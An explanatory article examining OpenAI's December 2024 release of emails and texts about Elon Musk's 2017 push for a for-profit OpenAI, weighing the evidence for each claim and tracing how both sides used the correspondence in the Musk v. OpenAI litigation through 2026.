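# OpenAI's December 2024 release of messages about Elon Musk's for-profit plans

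## The lawsuit that prompted the release

*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* is a web page that OpenAI (2024), the company that makes ChatGPT, published on 13 December 2024. It presents emails, text messages and company records from 2015 to 2023 in date order, with OpenAI's commentary. At the time, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, was asking a federal court in California to stop OpenAI from becoming a fully for-profit business. OpenAI replied that in 2017 Musk "not only wanted, but actually created, a for-profit". It said he demanded majority ownership, full control and the post of chief executive, and walked away when he did not get them.

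### OpenAI's founding and Musk's part in it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can outperform humans, benefits all of humanity. Musk helped launch it with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sat on its board and pledged $1 billion in donations, as OpenAI (2025) recounted in its counterclaims against him.

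He gave a small part of that. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who is presiding over the federal case, wrote of his "undisputed $44+ million donations" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Press reports of the 2026 trial give $38 million instead. Lokmat Times' *I’m a fool essentially providing free funding to OpenAI* (2024), drawing on Musk's court papers, listed over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, plus the lease of OpenAI's San Francisco office and its monthly overheads. The judge did not break her figure down, but the gap may come from what each count includes, since a count of cash alone would be lower than one that included rent.

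Altman ran the startup incubator Y Combinator when OpenAI began and later became OpenAI's chief executive. Brockman was its chief technology officer and is now its president. Sutskever was chief scientist until he left to start a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. Jared Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, appears because he registered the 2017 company for Musk, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported.

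By December 2024, Shivon Zilis was suing OpenAI alongside Musk. She had been the go-between for Musk and OpenAI in 2017 and later sat on OpenAI's board. In October 2022, she advised Altman by text on how to answer a complaint from Musk.

Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, but he was still technically a director. On 25 March, Zilis reminded him of this and told him he should send a one-line resignation effective 20 February, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the case's emails on the forum LessWrong.

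A year later OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Any surplus belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Altman said on 4 December 2024 that OpenAI had chosen this structure partly because Musk stopped funding it, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk wanted for-profit structure in 2017*.

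By then OpenAI was planning to go further and turn the business into a public benefit corporation (a "B-corp" in some of the messages), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would remain a separate entity. Musk's AI company, xAI, which he formed in March 2023 and announced that July, had the same legal form, as did the company Birchall registered in 2017.

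### From the state suit to the injunction motion

Musk first sued in a state court in San Francisco around the start of March 2024, represented by the law firm Irell & Manella. He alleged breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty, which is the duty to act in the interest of people who have entrusted you with their money or affairs. He said OpenAI had in effect become a subsidiary of Microsoft, its largest investor. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* that he sued as a donor and wanted the court to make OpenAI stop benefiting Microsoft and Altman personally.

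Within days of the lawsuit, OpenAI published its first batch of Musk's emails in a March post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). The post made a shorter version of the December argument. OpenAI wrote that Musk and the other founders had decided on a for-profit in late 2017, and that Musk "wanted majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO". It said he had donated less than $45 million, while other donors had given more than $90 million. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were among the post's five signatories.

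OpenAI's March post quotes four emails, none of them from 2017. Readers therefore had only OpenAI's own account of that year's negotiation, which was the most important part of the dispute. In November 2015 Musk urged the others to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and offered to cover whatever nobody else provided. In January 2016 he answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In February 2018 he endorsed a proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and in December 2018 he told OpenAI to raise billions a year "or forget it".

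If the case went on, more documents were likely to come out in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's internal records. Fortune (2024) reported on 12 March that OpenAI had asked the court to supervise Musk's demands closely because it feared he wanted a look at its technology. The article also said that more embarrassing emails might follow.

Musk withdrew the state suit in June. On 5 August he sued again in federal court, with lawyers led by Marc Toberoff. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of having "intentionally courted and deceived" him into financing the venture, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024) reported. He also invoked RICO, the federal law against racketeering.

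On 14 November, Toberoff filed an amended complaint that replaced the August version. Insurance Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024) reports that it had 26 claims in 107 pages, up from 15 in 83. Zilis and xAI joined as plaintiffs. Microsoft became a defendant, as did Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also listed as a defendant, although Musk's side had wanted him as a plaintiff and he had not answered them. Toberoff attached a set of early OpenAI emails as exhibits, so Musk's side too was now putting the founders' correspondence on the public record.

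On 29 November Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, together with xAI, asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from acting until the court has decided the case. They wanted the judge to bar OpenAI and the other defendants from:

1. making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI;
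2. having directors in common with Microsoft ("interlocking directorates"), or benefiting from competitively sensitive information wrongly obtained through such links;
3. converting the nonprofit to a for-profit enterprise, or transferring its material assets, including intellectual property;
4. causing the nonprofit to do business with any entity in which a defendant has a material financial interest.

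The first two requests rested on antitrust law, and the fourth on a California rule against self-dealing, which bars directors from steering a charity's business towards themselves. Musk's wishes in 2017 have little bearing on those requests but bear directly on the third, which his lawyers based on a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for the charitable purpose the donor gave it for. They said he had donated on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit.

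The District Court noted that, apart from the emails, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". OpenAI's certificates of incorporation said that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", but they could not show what Musk and the other founders had promised one another. The case for a trust therefore relied heavily on the founders' correspondence, and messages in which Musk pressed for a for-profit would weaken it.

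A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction ordinarily has to show that they are likely to win at trial, that they are likely to suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction would benefit the public. The federal appeals court for the western states also accepts "serious questions" about the merits in place of likely success, if the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the plaintiff and the other two conditions are met. Musk's lawyers gave notice of a hearing on 7 January 2025.

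OpenAI filed its opposition brief on 13 December, the day it published the December post. Berg (2024) reported in *OpenAI Slams Musk's 'Evidence-Free' Bid To Block For-Profit* that its lawyers called the motion "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor". They said there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had solicited Musk's donations subject to the commitments he described. The brief also included emails, according to Axios' *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk's lawsuit in court filing*, so the judge and the public received the argument on the same Friday. Musk's lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Star's *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024).

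In the post, OpenAI called the motion Musk's "fourth attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims". It had earlier called the amended complaint the third, so the first two were the state suit and the August complaint.

### What the December post contains

The page opens with a twelve-entry timeline from November 2015 to the founding of xAI in March 2023. In a short statement below it, OpenAI tells Musk that he "should be competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom". The page then repeats the timeline entries as headings, with the documents and more commentary underneath.

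OpenAI wrote the December headings as conclusions. In one, it said Musk had wanted "absolute control," a stronger claim than the "initial board control" it described in its March post.

Most of the documents are emails, reproduced as text with sender, recipients and time. Three text conversations appear as screenshots, two between Brockman and Zilis from 2017 and one between Altman and Zilis from October 2022. The release also includes registration records for two companies, xAI and the 2017 public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI removed email addresses and many names, including those of six people whom Brockman proposed as directors in January 2018, and blacked out whole passages in several emails. A reader cannot tell whether those passages would change the meaning of the rest. Axios cautioned that the post gave the emails "without full context".

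OpenAI's post includes no documents to support some of its commentary. For instance, OpenAI wrote that Musk told staff at a farewell meeting on 20 February 2018 to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, and that his plan to move OpenAI into Tesla came with an immediate $1 billion budget. The post has no record of the meeting and no message that mentions the budget.

Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* presented the December post as an addition to what OpenAI had already released, and the *OpenAI Email Archives* help identify what was added. The compiler marked messages from OpenAI's two posts with a paperclip and credited everything else to the court file, so a marked message that was not in the March post was very likely new in December.

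| Date | Document in the December post | Public before 13 December 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | Musk and Altman on OpenAI's legal structure | No |
| 19 February 2016 | Musk and Sutskever on research and hiring | No |
| June and July 2017 | Sutskever's reports on computing needs, with replies from Musk | No |
| 13 July and 4 September 2017 | Texts between Brockman and Zilis | No |
| 21 July 2017 | Musk and Brockman on China and a change of course | No |
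| 11 August 2017 | Musk on the "next step" for OpenAI | No |
| 13 September 2017 | Musk on shares and board seats | No |
| 15 September 2017 | Registration of Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. | An official filing, which OpenAI now publicized |
| 20 September 2017 | "Honest Thoughts", from Sutskever and Brockman, with replies | Yes, in the court file |
| 31 January 2018 | Musk on OpenAI's "certain failure" | Yes, in the court file |
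| 31 January 2018 | Brockman's answer | No |
| 17 December 2018 | Altman's progress report, with Musk's reply | No |
| 26 December 2018 | Musk on raising "billions per year" | Yes, in the March post |
| 11 March 2019 | Musk on having no financial interest (quoted only) | Yes, in the court file |
| October 2022 | Texts between Altman and Zilis | No |

The entries marked "in the court file" most likely came from the exhibits to Musk's amended complaint. The replies to "Honest Thoughts" certainly did, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers later cited them by their exhibit's docket number. Both sides were therefore relying on that exchange. OpenAI added the messages from July to mid-September 2017, in which the founders discussed a for-profit and Musk's share of it, and these filled the gap that the March post had left.

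The two published versions of the "Honest Thoughts" thread differ slightly in wording and give different times for two of the replies. Musk replied at 2:17 p.m. on 20 September 2017 that discussions were over. OpenAI's page gives the same time for his follow-up and for Altman's message of support for the nonprofit. The *OpenAI Email Archives*, whose compiler checked every email for accuracy, gives 3:08 p.m. for Musk's second message and 9:17 the next morning for Altman's. Three emails are unlikely to have been sent within one minute, so the repeated time on OpenAI's page looks like a copying error. By the archive's times, Altman took most of a day to answer.

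## What the messages show about Musk's 2017 for-profit plan

Musk's own emails leave little doubt that in September 2017 he was negotiating the terms of a for-profit OpenAI and wanted to control it, at least at first. Other claims in OpenAI's December post have weaker support. Some are based on messages in which somebody else described what Musk wanted, and a few appear only in OpenAI's commentary.

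| OpenAI's claim | Best evidence in the December post |
|---|---|
| Musk questioned the nonprofit structure in 2015 | Musk's email |
| Musk wanted initial control of the new company | Musk's email |
| A public benefit corporation was set up in September 2017 | Its registration record |
| Musk walked away from the talks | Musk's email |
| By July 2017 Musk doubted that a nonprofit was still right | Brockman's text to Zilis the same day |
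| Musk insisted on a majority of the shares | A text between Brockman and Zilis |
| Musk said he had to be chief executive | Sutskever and Brockman's email to him |
| Musk later turned down shares in OpenAI | Zilis's memory, in a 2022 text |
| Musk told Birchall to register the company | OpenAI's commentary only |
| Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars | OpenAI's commentary only |
| Musk's Tesla plan came with a $1 billion budget | OpenAI's commentary only |

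### Doubts about the nonprofit

Three weeks before OpenAI's launch in 2015, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on its board. Musk answered on 20 November that the lab should be independent of Y Combinator and that the structure did not seem optimal. In particular, he thought that giving staff Y Combinator stock as well as a salary from the nonprofit would muddy their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

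A member of OpenAI's legal team told CNBC that Musk had questioned the nonprofit model from the first day, according to NBC Bay Area. But he was not consistent. In another email that November, he suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity that would keep any surplus as cash reserves, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of exhibits from the 2026 trial. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show that in December he drafted an opening for the launch announcement that described OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

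A later email is better evidence for OpenAI's argument, although the December 2024 post does not include it. In that December 2016 email, which Field also lists, Musk told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". By then he had watched the nonprofit work for a year, and he worried that it lacked urgency compared with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

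In mid-2017 the cost of computing power gave the founders a further reason to reconsider. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. On 12 June Sutskever told Musk that almost all progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to link hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, for a single experiment, so a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the least expensive way to stop computing power from being a constraint.

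On 12 July, Sutskever said he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". The first year's cost was smaller than Musk's donations for 2017, but the expected costs of later years made the founders think about investors.

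Brockman met Musk the next day and texted Zilis a summary that night. They had talked about merging with Cerebras, a chip startup, and then about OpenAI's structure. By Brockman's account, Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The summary is second-hand, but Brockman wrote it within hours and sent it to Musk's go-between, who could easily have checked it. Brockman also wrote that Musk was going to Sun Valley to ask somebody for a donation, so Musk was still seeking charitable money.

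On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unknown date. Musk said he had a "tentative game plan" to discuss. On 11 August, after OpenAI's program beat top players at one-on-one Dota, he wrote: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

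OpenAI put these exchanges under the heading that it and Musk had "agreed that a for-profit was the next step". Musk's agreement could only be inferred from the summer emails, because Brockman wrote "for-profit" and Musk never spelled out what his next step was. Musk's email of 13 September removes most of the doubt, because he discusses common stock, preferred shares and directors appointed by investors, and a nonprofit has no shareholders.

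It is less clear what would have happened to the nonprofit. In Brockman's list, the for-profit simply comes after the nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes the 2017 idea as a for-profit subsidiary to support research. According to call notes published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form".

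### Musk's share of the company

The talks were already strained by late August. On 28 August Zilis emailed Musk seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to settle, including whether he required absolute control and how many hours he would work. The email is in the *OpenAI Email Archives* but not in the December post. Brockman and Sutskever could accept Musk having a lot of control if he gave the company a lot of time, or little control if he gave it little time, but not a lot of control for little time. Brockman leaned towards an equal split of the shares, but Zilis told Musk she disagreed with that.

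The pair's one fixed condition was an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power over the company spread more widely after an initial two or three years. They were open to Musk having control at the start if it was guaranteed to end. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

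OpenAI had said in its March post that Musk withheld funding in the middle of the negotiation and that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations. An August 2017 email listed by Field supports the claim that Musk withheld funding. In it, Birchall told Musk he had held off on the usual $5 million quarterly donation and asked whether to keep holding it back, and Musk said yes.

On 4 September, Brockman and Zilis texted each other about draft terms that would always give Musk three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger, and would give the board all the power. One of them added that Musk had "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI attributes that line to Zilis, but the *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. Either way, it is someone else's impression of how firm Musk sounded, though it would be stronger evidence from Zilis,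 who was Musk's liaison, than from Brockman, who was negotiating against him.

The evidence for the size of the stake is firmer. That month Birchall sent Musk a tidied version of a capitalization table, a list of who would own what, "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". Field reports that it gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, which left under 16% for everybody else. OpenAI says Musk "demanded" a majority, but here it appears in a proposal from his co-founders. They may have offered it because they knew he would accept nothing less. In another exchange about a capitalization table that September, Musk told them they were "pushing too hard".

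According to OpenAI, Musk said on one call that he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI released no notes of that call in December 2024. It repeated the figure in its 2025 counterclaims, and Brockman gave the same figure under oath in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Musk wanted 80 billion to colonise Mars* (2026). All these accounts come from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit.

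### Control of the board

Field reports that Sutskever had suggested a board with three seats for Musk and one each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk would have held half the votes, enough to block a decision but not to pass one alone. He replied just after midnight on 13 September, asking for four seats.

Musk proposed seven founding directors. Common stockholders would elect three, who in practice would be his co-founders, and investors who bought the first round of preferred shares would appoint the other four. Musk expected to hold a supermajority of that round. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He did not expect to fill his seats immediately.

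The change was to come from adding directors while Musk's four seats stayed fixed:

| Size of board | Musk's seats | Musk's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |

Musk's rough target was a board of 12 directors, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". He expected each new lead investor or ally to bring a director, and he also wanted some independent directors. He called 25% influence his minimum comfort level. He wrote that if everyone else they invited onto the board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

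Under his rules, however, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two members of a seven-person board could block an appointment. Musk set no deadline for expanding the board, so his four appointees could have stopped it from growing to eight and kept his majority for as long as he liked. Any two of his co-founders could also have kept out a newcomer they thought too close to Musk, but if both sides used their vetoes, the board would have stayed at seven with Musk in charge.

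Musk would have faced practical pressure to let the board grow. If OpenAI needed billions from outside investors who wanted seats, it could have lost that funding by refusing them. Musk also wrote that in his experience a single director's vote almost never decides anything. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reported his testimony that his majority would have been diluted. Brockman testified that Musk had said he would decide when to give up full control, according to Cyprus Mail.

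OpenAI's phrase "absolute control" is stronger than anything Musk wrote in the email. He asked for a majority that he said would be temporary, under rules that would let him make it permanent. OpenAI's lawyers were more careful in the counterclaims four months after the release, where they accused him of demanding sole control "at least in the short term".

### The company Birchall registered

Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. was incorporated in Delaware on 15 September 2017, two days after the board email. OpenAI compares the name to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation, the formal name of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

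The registration record shows that the company existed and when it was registered. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that Musk had ordered its creation, and a text from Musk that came out at trial supports the claim. In September 2017, he told Zilis and others that they should start "creating the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya", and added that there was still no word from Altman. Field lists the message among the exhibits.

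OpenAI's statement that Musk "actually created" a for-profit is therefore accurate, but Musk's text suggests that Brockman and Sutskever wanted the company too. OpenAI does not claim in the post that any staff, research or property moved into it. The founders had not yet agreed on who would control the company, and their talks ended within a week.

### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He said that he and Brockman had been considering their final commitment the day before when they realized they had kept serious concerns to themselves because they were afraid of damaging the relationship.

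Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, to work with him. But they objected to "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was very important to him. For example, they said, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had told them he hated the job.

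Musk had argued that his co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, saying that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual, and a threat to quit would have little effect. They reminded him of his own fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They thought it made no sense to design a company in which Musk could become the dictator when another structure would avoid the risk. Zilis had met the same resistance. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that she wrote to Birchall in a September email that the two of them could call it stupid, but that Brockman and Sutskever were "holding firm".

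The letter also contains material that is awkward for OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They credited Altman with holding firm on control, but told him they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. He wanted to be chief executive as well, and his reasons kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". OpenAI published this material but quoted none of it in its commentary.

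In its heading for the exchange, OpenAI says it "rejected Elon's terms". Brockman and Sutskever did object to the central term, but they asked all four men to meet that day and still wrote of "the company that we'll create". Musk ended the discussion nine minutes later, telling them to do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for them to create a startup. In his next message, he said he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

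In the commentary below the emails, OpenAI repeated Musk's statement that discussions were over but left out his demand about the nonprofit. That demand counts against the claim in the post's title, "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", though it does not show that he objected to for-profits on principle. A week earlier he was bargaining for control of one and had told Sutskever he had "a really good feeling about this". More likely, he did not want his donations to pay for a company other people would run.

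Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee not to leave to do something else, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*. Musk replied, "Ok". Zilis later added that Altman thought donations of tens of millions of dollars were achievable, while the other two hoped for hundreds of millions.

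### Tesla, and the later entries

OpenAI wrote that Musk then saw "certain failure" ahead unless OpenAI merged into Tesla. In his email of 31 January 2018, which OpenAI published, Musk did predict certain failure relative to Google, but he did not mention a merger. He proposed a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both. He wrote that expanding OpenAI would require far more donations and a stronger board. He also refused to support an initial coin offering (a public sale of digital tokens), although OpenAI says he had agreed to one earlier that month.

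The merger idea appears in the Tesla proposal from the March post. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote the proposal, and Musk forwarded it with his approval the next morning. Karpathy thought the carmaker could be OpenAI's "cash cow". Lopatto and Field report that Zilis also favoured the plan, writing that "Tesla solves the funding issue immediately". In their counterclaims, OpenAI's lawyers later mistakenly called the Tesla plan a "for-profit pivot". Karpathy had used those words for a different option, in which OpenAI would build its own product, and he thought that option was less promising.

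Brockman answered Musk's email that night. He wanted to expand OpenAI and thought its greatest asset was the "moral high ground". His list of ways to keep it began with "Try our best to remain a non-profit". Six months earlier, he had told Musk that the path must lead to a for-profit in 2018. But he did not rule out investors. He reported that the people he had met had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

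Field lists an email from November 2018, nine months after Musk resigned, in which he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game developer Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to find the resources to counter Google. The email only partly fits OpenAI's account of his departure. Musk's bid for control had failed five months before he left, and doubts about money arose between those two events.

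The release contains less about the following years. On 17 December 2018 Altman sent Musk a long update, mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, and offered to meet. Musk replied "Sounds good" and suggested Wednesday evening. OpenAI placed that reply beside the Microsoft deal, but Musk may only have been accepting the meeting. In his "billions per year" email nine days later, he did not specify what kind of organization should raise the money.

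OpenAI says it sent Musk an advance copy of its announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, and that his only feedback was to ask it to make clear that he had no financial interest. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show that he sent this request on 11 March, with a news article about the launch, five days after Altman sent him the draft. No written objection from him has appeared. But Field notes that Musk had also agreed to a phone call shortly before the launch, so he may have given other feedback that is not in the emails.

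OpenAI also claims that it offered Musk shares "multiple times". The evidence is a text conversation from October 2022, which documents one offer directly and an earlier one from memory. Musk had complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch", and Altman asked Zilis whether she had once offered Musk stock. She remembered that he had declined but thought Altman might have asked him directly. Altman then told Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped-profit company and would still be happy to provide it. According to Altman's message to Zilis, Musk replied that they should talk that week.

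The last entry concerns an open letter that Musk co-signed on 22 March 2023, thirteen days after forming xAI. The signatories wanted a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. That limit would apply to every laboratory that tried to overtake OpenAI, including xAI. OpenAI argues that because nobody else had a system at that level, "this was a call for only OpenAI to stop development", but this does not follow from its own description of the letter. OpenAI may have been the closest to the limit and so had the most to lose at first, and Musk's new company stood to gain from a delay, which is a reason to wonder about his motives.

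## How Musk's lawyers answered and how both sides used the record

Musk's lawyers gave the court their account of 2017 in a motion of 29 November, two weeks before OpenAI released the messages. In it, Musk and Zilis said Altman had promised in 2015 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, develop safe AI for the public and own the technology it built, and that Musk helped found and fund it on those terms. When Altman and Brockman "later proposed converting OpenAI to a for-profit enterprise", Musk told them on 20 September 2017 to go and do something on their own or continue with the nonprofit. The lawyers wrote that they answered with a "firm commitment", and that Musk then gave at least another $10,275,000 in cash because he believed them.

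The messages released in December undermine part of this account. Musk's lawyers said that Altman and Brockman proposed a for-profit and Musk refused, but a week before he refused, Musk asked for four of its seven board seats.

In one passage, the lawyers also joined two sentences from his 20 September email by adding "[or]", so that the quotation read "continue with OpenAI as a non-profit [or] I will no longer fund OpenAI". This makes nonprofit status the condition for his money. In the second of the original sentences, Musk said he would not fund OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". That most naturally means a promise not to quit, and Zilis seems to have understood it that way when she reported back to him two days later. The two demands were connected, because Musk did not want to pay people who were about to leave and start a company. But a few people's promise to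 stay in their jobs is much narrower than a promise that a charity will never change its form.

Musk's lawyers relied on a 2005 California case, *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. A donor had given $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, on the condition that its holder do basic research. The court let the donor sue over UCLA's failure to appoint a qualified person. Musk's lawyers called his gifts "in no material way different". But UCLA had accepted the donor's conditions, whereas OpenAI denied that Musk had set any conditions.

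Musk's lawyers argued that he had made his conditions clear "[n]o later than September 20, 2017". He had given most of the money by then, so they had to rely on the promises of 2015 for the earlier gifts. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) put his donations at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for the office lease. The same judge had written of more than $44 million a year earlier, and rent does not explain the difference, because the $38 million already includes it. After Musk left the board in February 2018, he paid just under $10 million more, for the office.

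### Statements and counterclaims in 2025

When two federal agencies supported the antitrust part of the injunction motion, Toberoff made a statement about "tech monopolies", according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*.

Toberoff came closer to addressing the founders' correspondence at a hearing on 4 February 2025, when the judge asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. He replied that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped*). That could explain the lack of a contract in 2015 and 2016, but it is a weaker explanation for late 2017, when Musk was threatening to stop paying and still got nothing firmer than emails.

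The judge refused the injunction on 4 March. TheWrap's *Elon Musk's Request to Stop OpenAI From Going For-Profit Blocked by Judge* carried statements from both sides. Toberoff said he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman had accepted Musk's gifts "knowing full well" that they were for the public's benefit. OpenAI said Musk's emails showed that he "wanted to merge a for-profit OpenAI into Tesla". Neither side answered the other, because Toberoff was talking about what Altman knew when he accepted the gifts and OpenAI was talking about what Musk wanted later.

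OpenAI (2025) repeated the Tesla claim in a post on 14 March. The claim combines two separate plans. In September 2017 Musk negotiated over a new for-profit company, and in February 2018 he endorsed Karpathy's proposal to attach OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, to Tesla. In the same post, OpenAI said Musk had been right in 2017 about the need to change its structure. It also denied planning any "conversion" of the nonprofit, which would hold a large stake in the proposed public benefit corporation.

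On 9 April OpenAI filed counterclaims in Musk's lawsuit, accusing him of a campaign of harassment. Its lawyers drew heavily on the December messages for their account of 2017, and they too used them selectively. They wrote that Musk "observed" that the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now", but the quoted words come from a text Brockman sent Zilis summarizing his conversation with Musk. They quoted Musk's demand to continue as a nonprofit, which OpenAI had left out of its December commentary, but then moved straight on to Tesla without mentioning Altman's reply that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers were relying on that reply as one of the assurances Musk had received.

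In its counterclaims, OpenAI also complained about the publicity around the case. It said Toberoff had called the abandoned state suit a "Goldfish" and the federal one a "Great White", and that Musk had called OpenAI "evil" and "a total scam" on X, his social network. None of the remarks it quoted were about what Musk had wanted in 2017.

### "Essentially philanthropic"

The dispute over the 2017 record became more specific after discovery produced Brockman's private notes. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) to rule on Musk's four remaining claims against it without a trial. A judge can do this when the important facts are not in real dispute. Musk's lawyers answered that OpenAI was trying to deny him any remedy on "technicalities", according to MLex's *Musk argues Microsoft, OpenAI can't avoid US suit over recapitalization*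 (2025).

The judge sent the case to trial on 15 January 2026. Toberoff said the ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances" to Musk, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. The next day, OpenAI published "The truth Elon left out". The post set passages from what OpenAI called Musk's "latest court filing" beside longer extracts from the notes those passages quoted.

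Those passages very probably come from Musk's opposition to summary judgment, because their exhibit numbers match those in the judge's order. A filing Musk made on 16 January instead concerned the remedies he would seek if he won, according to his later *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026).

In the passages that OpenAI reproduced, Musk's lawyers acknowledged that all the founders had discussed a for-profit arm, among other ideas. They no longer attributed the proposal to Altman and Brockman alone. They argued instead that Musk would accept a new entity only if it served the nonprofit's mission, and that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor".

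The second quotation comes from notes of a September 2017 call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. According to the notes, Musk said they had to work out "how do we transition from non-profit to something" that was essentially philanthropic and also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". He was describing a change, so the lawyers' word "remain" is misleading. By the end of the call, he had promised to look into the B-corp the next day and make it happen as quickly as possible.

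The fuller notes also help Musk in some ways. He said they must not "lose moral high ground" and that he would not shut down the nonprofit. OpenAI commented that Sutskever, not Musk, had suggested tying the for-profit to OpenAI's mission. Sutskever did propose a company "beholden to the mission", but only after Musk had said it should be essentially philanthropic.

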